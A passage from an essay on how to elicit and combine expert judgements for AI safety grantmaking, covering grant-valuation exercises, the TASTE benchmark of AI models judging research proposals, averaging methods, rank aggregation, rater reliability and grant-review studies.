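| 5 | 23 to 233 |
| 6 | 20 to 180 |

All six ranges include the values from 48 to 54, but overlap is weak evidence of agreement when ranges are wide. The first range would overlap with almost any other estimate, and only the third includes the possibility that the grant did harm.

It is also hard to tell how much difference the discussion made, because Sempere reported means before it and medians after it. One participant only read the notes, and another gave 80% ranges.

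Sempere suggested that participants may have converged because they learned the same facts from each other and sensibly reached similar conclusions, or because they gave in to social pressure and groupthink. These explanations can be hard to tell apart, since a group that defers to whoever knows a grant best may do better than one where everyone sticks to their own guess. Sempere called convergence a weak but positive sign of accuracy and proposed asking a separate group to value the same grants independently.

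Part of the agreement may also have come from Sempere, who had sent everyone a briefing on the grants that included some personal opinions. Some participants found these opinions useful.

### What the exercise cost, and a slower alternative

Each participant spent two to three hours on the grants. Sempere estimated the total, including the organiser's time, at 20 to 40 hours, or 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant, and thought practice might reduce that to one hour per grant. At the original speed, valuing the 300 to 1,000 grants that EA funders might make in a year would take the work of 0.5 to 2 full-time people. At $100 an hour, 40 hours would cost $4,000, about 0.1% of the $4 million in grants.

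For important decisions, Sempere nevertheless recommended spelling out how a grant might reduce risk and estimating each step. The post does this for the Oxford group. It assumes a 12% chance that someone builds human-level AI before 2030, a 30% chance that, if so, this happens in Britain, and a 90% chance that, if it happens there, DeepMind builds it. It also assumes that the group's work raises the chance that things go well from 50% to 55%.

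Multiplying 0.12 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.05 gives a 0.16% reduction in the risk of catastrophe. Sempere got half that, 0.081%, apparently because the calculation also included the 50%. When Sempere replaced the single numbers with ranges, the estimate rose to 0.52%.

An estimate that changes this much is imprecise, but other people can check it. Readers can change the 30% if they doubt it, or repeat the multiplication and find the missing factor of two. They could not find a similar error in a participant's judgement that the Oxford grant deserved 71 units out of 100.

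### What 50 blog readers would pay for a researcher

*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* used more raters and required less work from each. The blogger kept 50 of 61 responses, rejecting the others mostly because people failed a question that checked their understanding. Respondents compared the value of each item with that of one extra alignment researcher. The median answer was that $1 million for a good grantmaker was worth eight researchers, or $125,000 per researcher. Answers varied widely, and the blogger recommended the results only as a very rough starting point.

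The blogger also found no interesting differences between respondents with policy experience and those with technical experience, or when giving more weight to respondents who were more experienced or whom the blogger trusted more. This suggests that no single group determined the medians. But two groups can have the same median while their members disagree strongly, and all the respondents read the same blog.

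One commenter disputed the blogger's rounded figure of $100,000, noting that it was four to five times what it cost the MATS training programme to admit one more person. That makes expanding MATS look like good value. Another replied that the extra person would probably be weaker than the typical graduate in the question, and that someone has to pay for what participants learn before they apply. The first commenter thought the difference in quality was small, because each mentor chooses people by different criteria, so an extra place doesn't simply go to the next person on a single list.

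Other objections concerned policy. One commenter mostly agreed that $8.1 million was too low a value for the 5-point improvement in American AI policy, but said in its defence that the best AI think tanks were asking for $2 million to $5 million and seemed fairly influential, so $8 million might buy such an improvement.

The choice of items also made policy work hard to compare with technical work. Going by the medians, one extraordinary policy person was worth about 21 typical ones. A commenter thought the typical policy person described in the survey was badly underqualified compared with the typical technical researcher, and the extraordinary one overqualified. The commenter wanted an option in between, such as someone who had worked in government long enough to know how it operates, and would have valued that person at more than ten times the typical one.

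The ratios between the survey's medians are consistent with each other, unlike those in Sempere's experiments, because each comes from dividing one median by another. For example, improving policy was worth 65 typical researchers and an academic was worth 5, so improving policy was worth 13 academics. The respondents never compared academics with policy directly, so the consistency of these ratios is not evidence that the respondents were consistent. Possibly none of the 50 would have agreed with any given ratio.

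One commenter did find a sign that people had answered thoughtfully. Those who valued one kind of policy work highly tended to value other kinds too, and the same was true of outreach and technical work. The commenter added that this didn't mean the respondents' values were correct.

### Ten researchers judge similar proposals

The proposals in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) were much more alike. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 80 short research proposals for each question about AI safety. Several rounds of filtering reduced these to three per question, leaving 135 proposals on 45 questions. Each described a project that two people could do in about four months.

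Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals. Four of them scored each set of three from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher). They also rated their confidence in each set as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

This design separates learning from social pressure better than Sempere's discussion could. Two pairs discussed each set separately, so Baig and colleagues could check whether a person agreed more with the two raters in the other pair after the discussion. That agreement should increase if a conversation corrects people's mistakes, but not if it merely brings the two people in it closer to each other.

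The table shows how often raters and outsiders preferred the same proposal. Two people who chose at random would agree 50% of the time.

| Rater's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Overall, the raters agreed little more than expected by chance before discussion and no more than chance after it. Agreement was clearly above chance only in comparisons where raters felt strongly confident after discussion, which were fewer than a fifth of the total.

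Baig and colleagues report that discussion and filtering together raised agreement from 53% to 68%, but the two figures come largely from different sets of judgements. Among confident raters alone, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, which could be chance with only 76 comparisons before and 65 after. One sign that the discussion helped is that averaging a confident rater's first score with the partner's first score gave only 57%, so combining two opinions without a conversation did not have the same effect.

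The team also recorded the discussions and used an AI model to classify 129 disagreements. In 17%, one person had misread the proposal. In 9%, one person didn't know about earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. A conversation can settle many of these. But 23% came from different expectations about how AI systems or research techniques would behave, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. An organiser could reduce the last kind by saying how much each quality counts.

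In an earlier trial by the same team, researchers compared proposals written by people with ones written by AI. Each kind won about half the time, but the raters also agreed with each other only about half the time, so the team attributed the result mostly to noise. A funder who didn't know about the low agreement could mistake the even split for evidence that the two kinds were equally good.

### Where the 77% comes from

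To test AI models, Baig and colleagues needed pairs of proposals with a clear winner. They kept a pair only if one researcher was strongly confident in both scores after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. This left 166 pairs. Four proposals appeared in more than 10 pairs each, one of them in 40, so the team limited each proposal to 10 pairs, which left 92. The 135 proposals form 9,045 possible pairs, so the benchmark contains about 1% of them.

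Other researchers agreed with the chosen winner 77% of the time on the pairs that a confident researcher found easiest to separate. This doesn't show how often two safety researchers would agree across all the applications a funder receives. The selection wasn't circular, because it used one person's confidence and scores rather than whether others agreed. But requiring a two-point gap did make agreement more likely, raising it from 68% to 83% among confident judgements about proposals for the same question.

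The 77% is also imprecise. It covers 85 pairs, because the outside raters' scores tied on the other seven. For many pairs, no outside rater had scored both proposals, so when the proposals answered different questions, Baig and colleagues picked an outside rater's score for each one separately. Agreement was 83% in the 50 pairs where the same outside rater had scored both proposals, and about 70% when the four most common proposals were left out.

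Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 winning choices, and four supplied none. A model that does well on TASTE may therefore have learned those two researchers' preferences.

The raters also had little time. They spent 90 minutes alone on 15 proposals, or six minutes each, and then discussed each one for about four minutes. With an hour to judge each four-month project, they might have chosen different winners. A model's low score could therefore reflect poor labels from the raters as well as poor judgement by the model.

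### AI models as raters

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on the 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest, at 41%. Every model except Fable 5 scored within the range that guessing could easily produce. Even 60% is weak evidence by itself, because if 19 models guessed independently, the best would score about 60% on average.

Fable 5 may still have some real ability to pick the winning proposal. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort reasoning, and it improved by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time. It also chose the winner in 69% of pairs where the proposals answered different questions, but in only 31% of pairs where both answered the same question. The models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question better, although they were told to judge the idea itself. Hiding the question raised five models'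 average score on the same-question pairs by 17 percentage points, but there were only 18 such pairs.

Newer models did not always score higher. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 51%, while Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, scored 56%. Chance could explain a gap of that size.

The gap between 60% and 77% overstates how far models lag behind a single expert, because the researchers had discussed the proposals with each other. Before discussion, they agreed 53% of the time. That figure covers all their comparisons for the same question, including the hard ones, so it isn't directly comparable with the models' scores. But it gives a funder little reason to expect that one researcher, reading quickly and alone, would do much better than the models.

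*InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of ordinary AI research, found a much closer match. Three experts scored 72 AI-written ideas on six qualities, including importance, novelty and soundness. GPT-6 Astra's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts' scores, compared with an average of 0.57 among the experts themselves. The model agreed with the experts about as closely as they agreed with one another on every quality except soundness, where it agreed less. Weaker models had lower correlations with the experts, down to 0.43.

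If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.57 means that two experts prefer the same idea in about 69% of pairs. These experts therefore agreed much more than the TASTE researchers did before discussion, which may be because of the items they rated. The 72 ideas came from six systems and covered 12 fields, so some were probably much better or more detailed than others. The TASTE proposals all came from one process that had already removed the weakest. A model might help funders reject poor applications, but help much less in choosing between good ones.

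The InsightPro result also warrants caution, partly because GPT-6 Astra judged ideas it had generated itself. Liu and colleagues found that scores for soundness and overall quality rose when the same idea was described more fully. A model and an expert could therefore agree partly because both reward detail.

### What agreement reveals about accuracy

When two estimates of the same quantity contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and the gap between them sets a minimum for the larger error. Yagudin's answers of 400 and 33 differ by a factor of 12, so whatever the true ratio is, at least one is wrong by a factor of 3.5 or more (the square root of 12). Moorhouse's and Leech's ranges differ by 7.5 orders of magnitude, so at least one is wrong by a factor of more than 5,000.

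The same reasoning applies to choices between two proposals. When two raters disagree, only one can be right. If they agree on 53% of pairs, their average accuracy is at most 53% + 47%/2 = 76.5%, which they reach only if they are right every time they agree. For the selected TASTE pairs, 77% agreement limits average accuracy to 88.5%.

These are upper limits. The lower limit for 77% agreement is an average accuracy of 11.5%, which would occur if the raters were wrong every time they agreed. Experts are unlikely to be that bad, but agreement alone can't rule it out. If the raters' errors were independent and they did better than chance, 77% agreement would imply that each was right about 87% of the time. The TASTE researchers came from two overlapping parts of one small field, so their errors may well not be independent.

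Measuring raters' accuracy means comparing their choices with what happened later. *TastyBench* tries this with AI models, asking them to predict from summaries which papers will gain citations faster. The leading models it tested did quite badly. But the team behind it suspects that citations are a flawed measure, and safety funders have another reason to doubt it, since a paper can gain citations quickly without making any AI system safer.

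## Combining raters who disagree

People who rate the same item usually give different ratings. Combining the ratings into one number treats some of the disagreement as error and discards it, so an organiser first needs to know why the raters disagree.

### What the disagreement is about

Suppose one expert rates deceptive models 5 for severity and another rates them 2. There are at least four possible reasons:

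| Source | How it could produce a 5 and a 2 | What the organiser can do |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | One counts every false statement to a user, the other only plots against the developer | Reword the question and ask again |
| Facts | They expect future models to behave differently | Share the evidence, then combine the estimates |
| Values | They expect the same harms, but one cares more about damage to democracy | Show the funder both views |
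| Use of the scale | They expect the same harms and weigh them alike, but one gives 5s freely | Correct for strictness |

Asking each rater for a sentence of explanation will often show why they disagree. The pattern of answers can also help. In Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, three specialists in motor neurone disease answered ten questions whose answers the organisers knew. One specialist's answers differed sharply from the others' on the four questions that asked for a number of people per 100,000, but not on the six that asked for a percentage. The three specialists' answers moved closer together after they discussed those four questions. The outlying specialist had probably misjudged the unit, and averaging the original answers would have included that mistake in the group's answer.

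Raters can also agree about an item's faults and still score it differently. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) describes a mock review of grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Each reviewer scored consistently, but reviewers differed in how much they lowered a score for a given number of weaknesses.

Differences in values should be handled separately because neither rater is wrong. If half a panel cares mostly about deaths and half about democracy, the average may match nobody's view, and inviting two more people from one side would change it. The organiser can avoid this by asking experts only for factual estimates, such as the likely number of deaths and the chance of authoritarian rule. The funder then decides how much each kind of harm should count.

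### Correcting for strict and generous raters

The generous and strict experts described earlier agreed on the order of three risks, but because each rated only two of them, all three averaged 3. Both rated deception, and the generous one scored it two points higher. The organiser can take one point off each of the generous expert's ratings and add one to each of the strict expert's:

| Risk | Generous expert | Strict expert | Corrected average |
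|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen | not rated | 3 becomes 4 | 4 |
| Deception | 4 becomes 3 | 2 becomes 3 | 3 |
| Cyberattack | 3 becomes 2 | not rated | 2 |

With a longer list, the organiser fits a model in which each rating is the sum of the item's level, the rater's generosity and random error. Least squares estimates all the levels and generosities together. As with paired comparisons, the raters' lists must overlap. In this example, the whole correction depends on the two experts' ratings of deception. If they actually disagree about deception, the correction will treat that disagreement as a difference in generosity and wrongly adjust the ratings of the other two risks.

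A simpler method subtracts each rater's own average from their ratings, but it can produce badly wrong rankings when raters see different items. For example, if one expert rates three grave risks 5, 5 and 4, and another rates three mild ones 2, 1 and 1, the top mild risk scores +0.67 after subtraction and the top grave risks only +0.33, so a mild risk ranks first.

Even when all raters score the same items, subtracting each rater's average discards the overall level of their scores. A rater who gives every proposal a low score may be strict, or may be right that none of them deserves money.

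Some organisers also divide by the spread of each rater's scores, so that everyone uses the same amount of the scale. This discards how strongly a rater prefers one item to another, so scores of 3, 3, 3 and 4 become identical to scores of 1, 1, 1 and 5. With ratio judgements, rescaling would hide differences as large as the one between Moorhouse's and Leech's ranges, and such differences could change which works a funder should pay for.

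Correcting for each rater's general strictness may not reduce disagreement much. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 89,284 reviews of 24,690 applications to four Norwegian funders. It distinguishes three kinds of unwanted variation: level noise comes from how strict a reviewer is in general, pattern noise from how a reviewer reacts to particular applications, and occasion noise from differences between one day and another. Removing all the level noise reduced the average disagreement by only about 1.5%.

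Correcting for strictness helped much more in Benton and Gallacher's study of essay marking, so the benefit varies. An organiser can compare the rankings with and without the correction, then check whether any item that moves a long way had unusually strict raters.

### Mean, median and geometric mean

Suppose five raters say research project A is worth 0.5, 1, 2, 10 and 1,000 times as much as project B. The arithmetic mean, which adds the answers and divides by five, is about 203. The median, or middle answer, is 2. The geometric mean, which multiplies the answers and takes the fifth root, is about 6.3.

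One rater's answer accounts for nearly all of the arithmetic mean. The median would be the same whether that rater said 20 or 20 million, which protects the result from a typing error but also ignores a rater with good reason to think A is exceptional. The geometric mean gives the high answer some influence without letting it dominate.

For ratios, the arithmetic mean has another problem. Suppose three raters say that A is worth 100, 1 and 0.01 times as much as B. The organiser could equally well write their answers as the value of B relative to A:

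| Ratio | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A relative to B | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 34 | 1 |
| B relative to A | 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 34 | 1 |

The arithmetic mean makes A worth 34 times as much as B if the organiser uses B as the unit, but B worth 34 times as much as A if the unit is A. The geometric mean gives a ratio of 1 in either case.

The median also gives 1 here, but medians of ratios can be inconsistent with each other. Suppose three raters put A at 2, 1 and 10 times B, and B at 2, 10 and 1 times C. Both medians are 2, which implies that A is worth 4 times C. But the raters' own values for A relative to C are 4, 10 and 10, with a median of 10. Geometric means avoid this problem because the geometric mean for A relative to C always equals the product of the geometric means for A relative to B and B relative to C.

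### The case for averaging expected values

A funder who wants to do the most good on average has a reason to prefer the arithmetic mean, provided that the numbers being averaged are values rather than ratios. Suppose three raters value a grant at 1,000, 1 and 1 units of good, and the funder thinks each is equally likely to be right. The grant's expected value is (1,000 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3, or 334 units, while the geometric mean is only 10. If another grant would certainly produce 50 units for the same price, a funder using the geometric mean would choose that one, even though the first has a higher expected value.

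The ratios of 100, 1 and 0.01 don't contain enough information for this calculation. These three sets of beliefs all produce them:

| What the three raters believe | Average value of A | Average value of B |
|---|---|---|
| A is worth 100, 1 and 0.01 units; B is always worth 1 | 34 | 1 |
| A is always worth 1 unit; B is worth 0.01, 1 and 100 | 1 | 34 |
| A is worth 10, 1 and 0.1 units; B is worth 0.1, 1 and 10 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

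A funder should prefer A in the first case and B in the second, and be indifferent in the third. To tell which case applies, the organiser has to ask raters for values in a unit that means the same to everyone, such as expected deaths prevented. Otherwise, a rater who uses a smaller unit will give larger numbers, which will dominate the average.

The choice of mean therefore depends on what the spread represents. If the raters are all estimating the same amount, and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean estimates it well. If the answers describe different things that could happen, the funder should take the arithmetic mean, as for an expected value. The spread in a panel's answers usually has both causes. The rater who said 1,000 may know about a rare but huge benefit, or may have overestimated. The organiser can ask that rater how likely the benefit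 is, and ask for an expected value that includes the chance of being wrong.

Averaging probabilities raises similar questions. Suppose three experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 20%, 10% and 0%. The arithmetic mean is 10%, but the geometric mean is zero. With the geometric mean, one expert can rule out a catastrophe for the whole group, which Williams and colleagues cite as a reason to use the arithmetic mean.

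Averaging can also be too cautious when raters hold different evidence. Satopää (2017), in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, gives the example of two doctors who each put the chance that a patient is healthy at 90%. One has seen only a scan and the other only a blood test. Someone who had seen both results would be more than 90% sure, but every kind of average gives 90%.

Suppose two experts both put the chance of an AI disaster at 5%, and each moved to 20% after seeing a different piece of evidence. Each piece multiplied the odds by 4.75. If the two pieces are independent given whether the disaster will happen, someone who knew both would multiply the starting odds of 1 to 19 by 4.75 twice and reach 54%. If both experts had read the same report instead, the combined estimate would stay at 20%. The organiser can't choose between these figures without asking what each expert's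 estimate relies on.

### Grants that may do harm

The geometric mean fails if a rater thinks a grant could do more harm than good. Suppose three raters value a grant at 100, −1 and −10 units. The product is 1,000 and its cube root is 10, so the result is positive although two of the three raters think the grant is harmful. If the second rater took a more favourable view and changed −1 to +1, the result would drop to −10. If there are two raters and they give 4 and −9, the geometric mean is not a real number. A single rating of zero also makes the result zero, whatever the other ratings are.

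The arithmetic mean and the median both allow negative ratings, but one can be positive when the other is negative. For ratings of 100, −1 and −10, the mean is about 30 and the median is −1. A funder using the mean would make the grant because one rater expects a large benefit, while a funder using the median would reject it because most raters expect some harm.

This problem matters in practice because participants in Sempere's experiment with real safety grants disagreed about whether some grants had done harm. An organiser could ask raters to estimate expected benefit and expected harm separately, each as a positive number, then combine the estimates of each across raters and subtract the harm from the benefit. The separate estimates would also show the funder whether a grant with a net value near zero is expected to do very little or to have large benefits and harms that cancel out.

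### Combining ranks

Another approach ignores the sizes of the ratings and uses only the order in which each rater ranks the items. One common rule, the Borda count, gives an item a point for every item a rater ranks below it. Strict and generous raters have equal influence, and nobody can dominate the result by giving an enormous rating.

When rankings are combined by points, the winner can depend on which other risks are on the list. Suppose three raters rank deception above cyberattack above fraud, and two rank cyberattack above fraud above deception. If first place earns 2 points and second place earns 1, cyberattack wins with 7 points, ahead of deception with 6 and fraud with 2. Without fraud, which nobody ranked first, deception beats cyberattack by three votes to two.

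Deciding each pair by majority vote avoids that problem but can fail to produce an order. Here are three raters and three risks:

| Rater | Most severe | Second | Least severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pathogen | Cyberattack | Deception |
| 2 | Cyberattack | Deception | Pathogen |
| 3 | Deception | Pathogen | Cyberattack |

Raters 1 and 3 rank the pathogen above cyberattack, raters 1 and 2 rank cyberattack above deception, and raters 2 and 3 rank deception above the pathogen. Each majority is two to one, so the group's preferences form a cycle even though each rater's own ranking is consistent.

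If the organiser runs a knockout contest, the winner depends on which two risks are compared first. If the pathogen faces cyberattack first, the pathogen wins that round but loses the next to deception. If cyberattack faces deception first, cyberattack wins that round but loses the next to the pathogen. The Borda count gives all three risks 3 points. The Bradley–Terry model would also give them equal strengths, so a funder who saw only its scores might think the raters considered the risks equally severe.

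Majority votes can fail to produce a consistent ranking when most raters place risk A above B, most place B above C, and most place C above A. Adding votes from similar raters wouldn't necessarily fix this. Asking raters how much worse one risk is than another might, because a rater who sees two risks as nearly equal would then have less influence on how that pair is ranked.

### Estimating each rater and the group together

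An organiser could fit each rater's ratio judgements separately and then average the results. But this gives the same weight to careful raters and erratic ones, and to someone who answered 40 questions and someone who answered 15. Moss instead fits a mixed-effects model, which estimates the individual values and the group's values at the same time. It has two layers:

log(rater *k*'s ratio of *i* to *j*) = *b*<sub>ik</sub> − *b*<sub>jk</sub> + noise

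*b*<sub>ik</sub> = β<sub>i</sub> + rater *k*'s deviation on item *i*

Here *b*<sub>ik</sub> is the logarithm of the value that rater *k* puts on item *i*, and β<sub>i</sub> is the corresponding logarithm for the group. The first layer allows for careless answers and the second for real differences of opinion.

The model moves a rater's unusual estimate towards the group's, and moves it further when that rater's answers are noisy. Suppose the group values a work at 10, and one rater's answers imply 1,000. If the typical spread of raters' true opinions equals the uncertainty in this rater's estimate, the model adjusts the estimate to 100, which is halfway on a logarithmic scale. If the rater had given many consistent answers, the estimate would stay closer to 1,000.

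Moss applied the model to the six researchers and their 15 works, with the paper "Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" fixed at a value of 1. The group's 95% interval for Shannon's "A Mathematical Theory of Communication" ran from 44 to 10,740, a factor of about 240. Leech's answers alone had given a range from about 135 to 150,000, so pooling reduced the uncertainty but left a great deal. If Shannon's paper had cost 1,000 times as much to produce as the reference paper, a funder still couldn't tell which was better value.

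Even this interval depends on the model's assumptions. When Moss allowed a rater's deviations on different works to be correlated, the interval became 68 to 9,602. Moss thinks the first version has the wrong level of uncertainty, and suggests allowing some works to be harder to value than others. Neither change would settle what the raters meant by "value", a term some of them had found unclear.

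An organiser who expects harmful items, whose negative values have no logarithm, could use a similar two-layer model on values in a common unit.

### How many raters are enough

Averaging more raters raises reliability, the share of the variation in scores that isn't error. If one rater's reliability is *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *n* raters:

*R*<sub>n</sub> = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

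With *r* = 0.2, ten raters give 2 ÷ 2.8 = 0.71, and sixteen give 3.2 ÷ 4 = 0.80. Going from 0.80 to 0.90 would take another 20 raters. The table shows how much the starting value matters:

| Reliability of one rater | 3 raters | 10 raters | 16 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

The reliability of an average rating depends on the number of raters per item. The IAPS survey had 53 respondents but only about five ratings for each research area. If a single rating had a reliability of 0.2, the average of five would have a reliability of 0.56, and the average of the three ratings behind the top area's importance score would have a reliability of 0.43. For the smallest group in the MIT study, with 34 experts, the figure would be 0.89. These figures are illustrative, because neither study's results show that 0.2 is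 the right value.

The formula also assumes that raters' errors are independent. If raters share an error, the formula counts it as a real difference between items, so reliability can be high even when the ranking is wrong.

### What grant reviewers' scores show

Grant review provides much more data than AI risk surveys do. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) analyzed 412 scientists' reviews of 48 applications for R01s, NIH's main research grants. Each application had about 26 reviewers, far more than the usual three. The team estimated that averaging three reviewers' scores for overall impact gives a reliability of only 0.2. They estimated that reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers for overall impact and 17 to 21 for the significance of the research, which is perhaps the quality closest to "importance" in a ranking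 of AI safety work.

Reviewers agreed most in their scores for the applicant, perhaps because they can count publications and past grants. Forscher and colleagues point out that such shortcuts increase agreement without making the scores more accurate.

A smaller 2018 study by Pier and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin found even less agreement. In their mock review, 43 scientists scored 25 applications, and the estimated reliability was zero. Some people have cited this result as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary.

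*When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) disputes that reading. NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, so they were probably all good, and reliability falls when the items being rated are similar. Suppose the true quality of all applications has a variance of 1, and reviewers' errors have a variance of 2. One reviewer's reliability is then 1 ÷ (1 + 2) = 0.33. If true quality within a shortlist has a variance of only 0.2, reliability drops to 0.2 ÷ 2.2 = 0.09, even though the variance of reviewers' errors is the same.

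When each application has few reviewers, the estimated reliability can also be zero by chance. The 95% interval in the 2018 study ran from 0 to 0.14. If a single reviewer's reliability were 0.14, the average of three reviewers would have a reliability of 0.33.

The estimates for full sets of applications are higher:

| Applications | Reliability of one reviewer | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|---|
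| 2,076 to NIH (Erosheva and colleagues) | 0.34 | 0.61 with three reviewers |
| 72 in a biomedical programme (Erosheva and colleagues) | 0.37 | 0.64 with three reviewers |
| 24,690 to four Norwegian funders (Hesselberg and colleagues) | 0.18 to 0.29 | 0.50 to 0.65 with about 3.5 to 4.7 reviewers |

When Erosheva and colleagues kept only the better-scoring two-thirds of the NIH applications, their estimate also fell to zero. They selected those applications by the same scores they were testing, which probably exaggerates the fall because selecting on an average also removes some of its variation. The direction of the effect is still clear, and it applies to Forscher and colleagues' sample too, because NIH eventually funded every application in that sample.

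Reviewers therefore seem more useful for removing weak applications than for ordering strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports a similar pattern with a hypothetical funding cut-off, where pairs of reviewers agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones. Forscher and colleagues suggest choosing at random among sound applications, which would at least avoid spending reviewers' time on distinctions they can't make.

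Reviewers can give close scores and still have low reliability. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework* found high agreement among reviewers of European grants, but suggested that the agreement may partly reflect the high quality of the proposals. In the Norwegian data, the Foundation Dam's reviewers gave closer scores than any other funder's reviewers but had the lowest reliability, 0.18. Nearly all of their scores fell in a narrow range, so even small disagreements could change the order of the proposals.

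Choosing better-informed reviewers might not raise agreement either. Hesselberg and colleagues expected subject specialists to agree more than other reviewers, but they disagreed about 15% more. Specialists may notice more debatable points, or they may have received the hardest applications. Reviewers responsible for a more thorough review disagreed about 6% less. To reach a reliability of 0.75, the four funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application, more than most funders can afford.

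### When rankings settle

Health researchers have studied how large a panel must be before its ranking stops changing much. They studied panels that used the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) method, in which experts propose research ideas and then score the combined list. The experts answer yes, no or not sure to questions about each idea, such as whether the research could lead to an effective treatment. An idea's score is the average over all the questions.

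Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, used the scores that 91 experts had given to 205 ideas on newborn health. They drew 1,000 random panels from those experts for each panel size tested and compared the resulting rankings with the full panel's. With 15 experts, the top 20 typically included 12 of the full panel's top 20, compared with about two expected by chance. The overlap was 15 with 55 experts and only 16 with 90. For the whole list, the rank correlation reached 0.95 with 45 experts.

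*Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)* (Rudan, 2025) describes rankings as very stable with 45 to 55 scorers. This is true of the whole list, but a funder paying for the top 20 would still see about five of them change. Some exercises have used far fewer scorers, including the first one, in which six South African experts scored 63 ideas.

These numbers can't be applied directly to AI risks because they come from one exercise with its own ideas and questions. They also measure how closely small panels match a larger one from the same pool. If that pool leaves out people with a different view, the ranking will stabilize without reflecting that view.

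Yoshida and colleagues found signs of this. The 53 experts based in rich countries and the 38 in poorer ones shared only 8 of their top 20 ideas. Some of the gap is chance, because two small, separate panels will differ more from each other than a panel does from the larger group it came from. But the two groups also gave different median scores for whether an idea could greatly reduce disease, with 32 out of 100 in rich countries and 54 in poorer ones.

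The combined ranking favoured the larger group. The ideas that experts in poorer countries ranked fourth, sixth, seventh and eighth were all missing from the overall top 20. Adding raters in the same proportions would have made that outcome more stable.

### Separate answers, Delphi rounds and discussion

The organiser also has to decide whether raters should discuss their ratings with each other. Raters can correct each other's misunderstandings in a discussion, but a confident rater could also sway the rest.

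Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, tested the effect of discussion on agreement. They divided 42 experienced NIH reviewers into four panels and drew each panel's applications from the same pool of 25. The table uses a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce:

| Scores | Agreement within a panel | Agreement between panels |
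|---|---|---|
| Assigned reviewers, before discussion | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.67 | −0.05 |

After discussion, members of the same panel agreed much more closely, but the panels differed more from one another. On a scale where 1 is best, reviewers on three panels gave one application average scores of 3.0, 2.3 and 2.3 before discussion. The panels' final scores were 5.0, 2.6 and 2.1. Someone who watched only one of those meetings would have seen reviewers reach a reasonable consensus.

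Reviewers often explained their scores or challenged other people's, and the team thinks each panel developed its own idea of what a score meant. The comparison between panels is less certain than the one within them, because only 12 applications were discussed by more than one panel. It also measures agreement rather than accuracy, so if one panel had found a fatal flaw that the others missed, its scores would have moved away from theirs even though it was right.

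To measure accuracy, the organiser needs questions with known answers. Williams and colleagues used their ten medical questions to compare individual experts, a simple average of their separate answers, and a structured discussion called the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF). In SHELF, experts first answer alone, then see everyone's answers and discuss them with a facilitator. Finally, they agree on what a neutral observer who had heard the whole discussion would believe.

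| Method | Average squared error of the best guess (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single expert | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| Simple average | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Weights based on past accuracy | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| SHELF discussion | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

The last two columns show scores for the whole range of values that a method treats as plausible, and a method scores better when it puts high probability on the truth. Discussion did better than the simple average on all three measures. This may be partly because the experts read the questions more carefully. On two questions, all of them had guessed too high, and they moved closer to the truth after reconsidering the time period in the question.

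Three experts and ten questions are too few to show that discussion generally works better. The experts had also answered the same questions before the meeting, so a second attempt alone might have improved their answers. A trained facilitator who starts from written answers may get different results from an ordinary committee, where a senior member can speak first. Discussion also produced narrower ranges, which would be a fault if the experts had become overconfident.

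A Delphi study falls between the two approaches. Raters see each other's answers and comments anonymously, so they can spot a misreading without knowing which answer came from the most senior person, though they may still drift towards the majority. Williams and colleagues couldn't test Delphi alongside SHELF because the same experts can't go through both without the first influencing their answers in the second.

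The organiser of a Delphi study could measure its effect on accuracy by including calibration questions and comparing errors in the first and last rounds. Ideally, a second group would answer the same questions twice without seeing anyone else's answers. If both groups improved equally, the benefit would come from thinking again rather than from feedback.

Without such a test, a sensible procedure is to collect ratings separately, let the raters discuss their largest disagreements, and then ask them to rate again in private. Keeping both sets lets the organiser see which ratings changed, and someone should be able to name the fact or argument behind each change.

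### When one number is not enough

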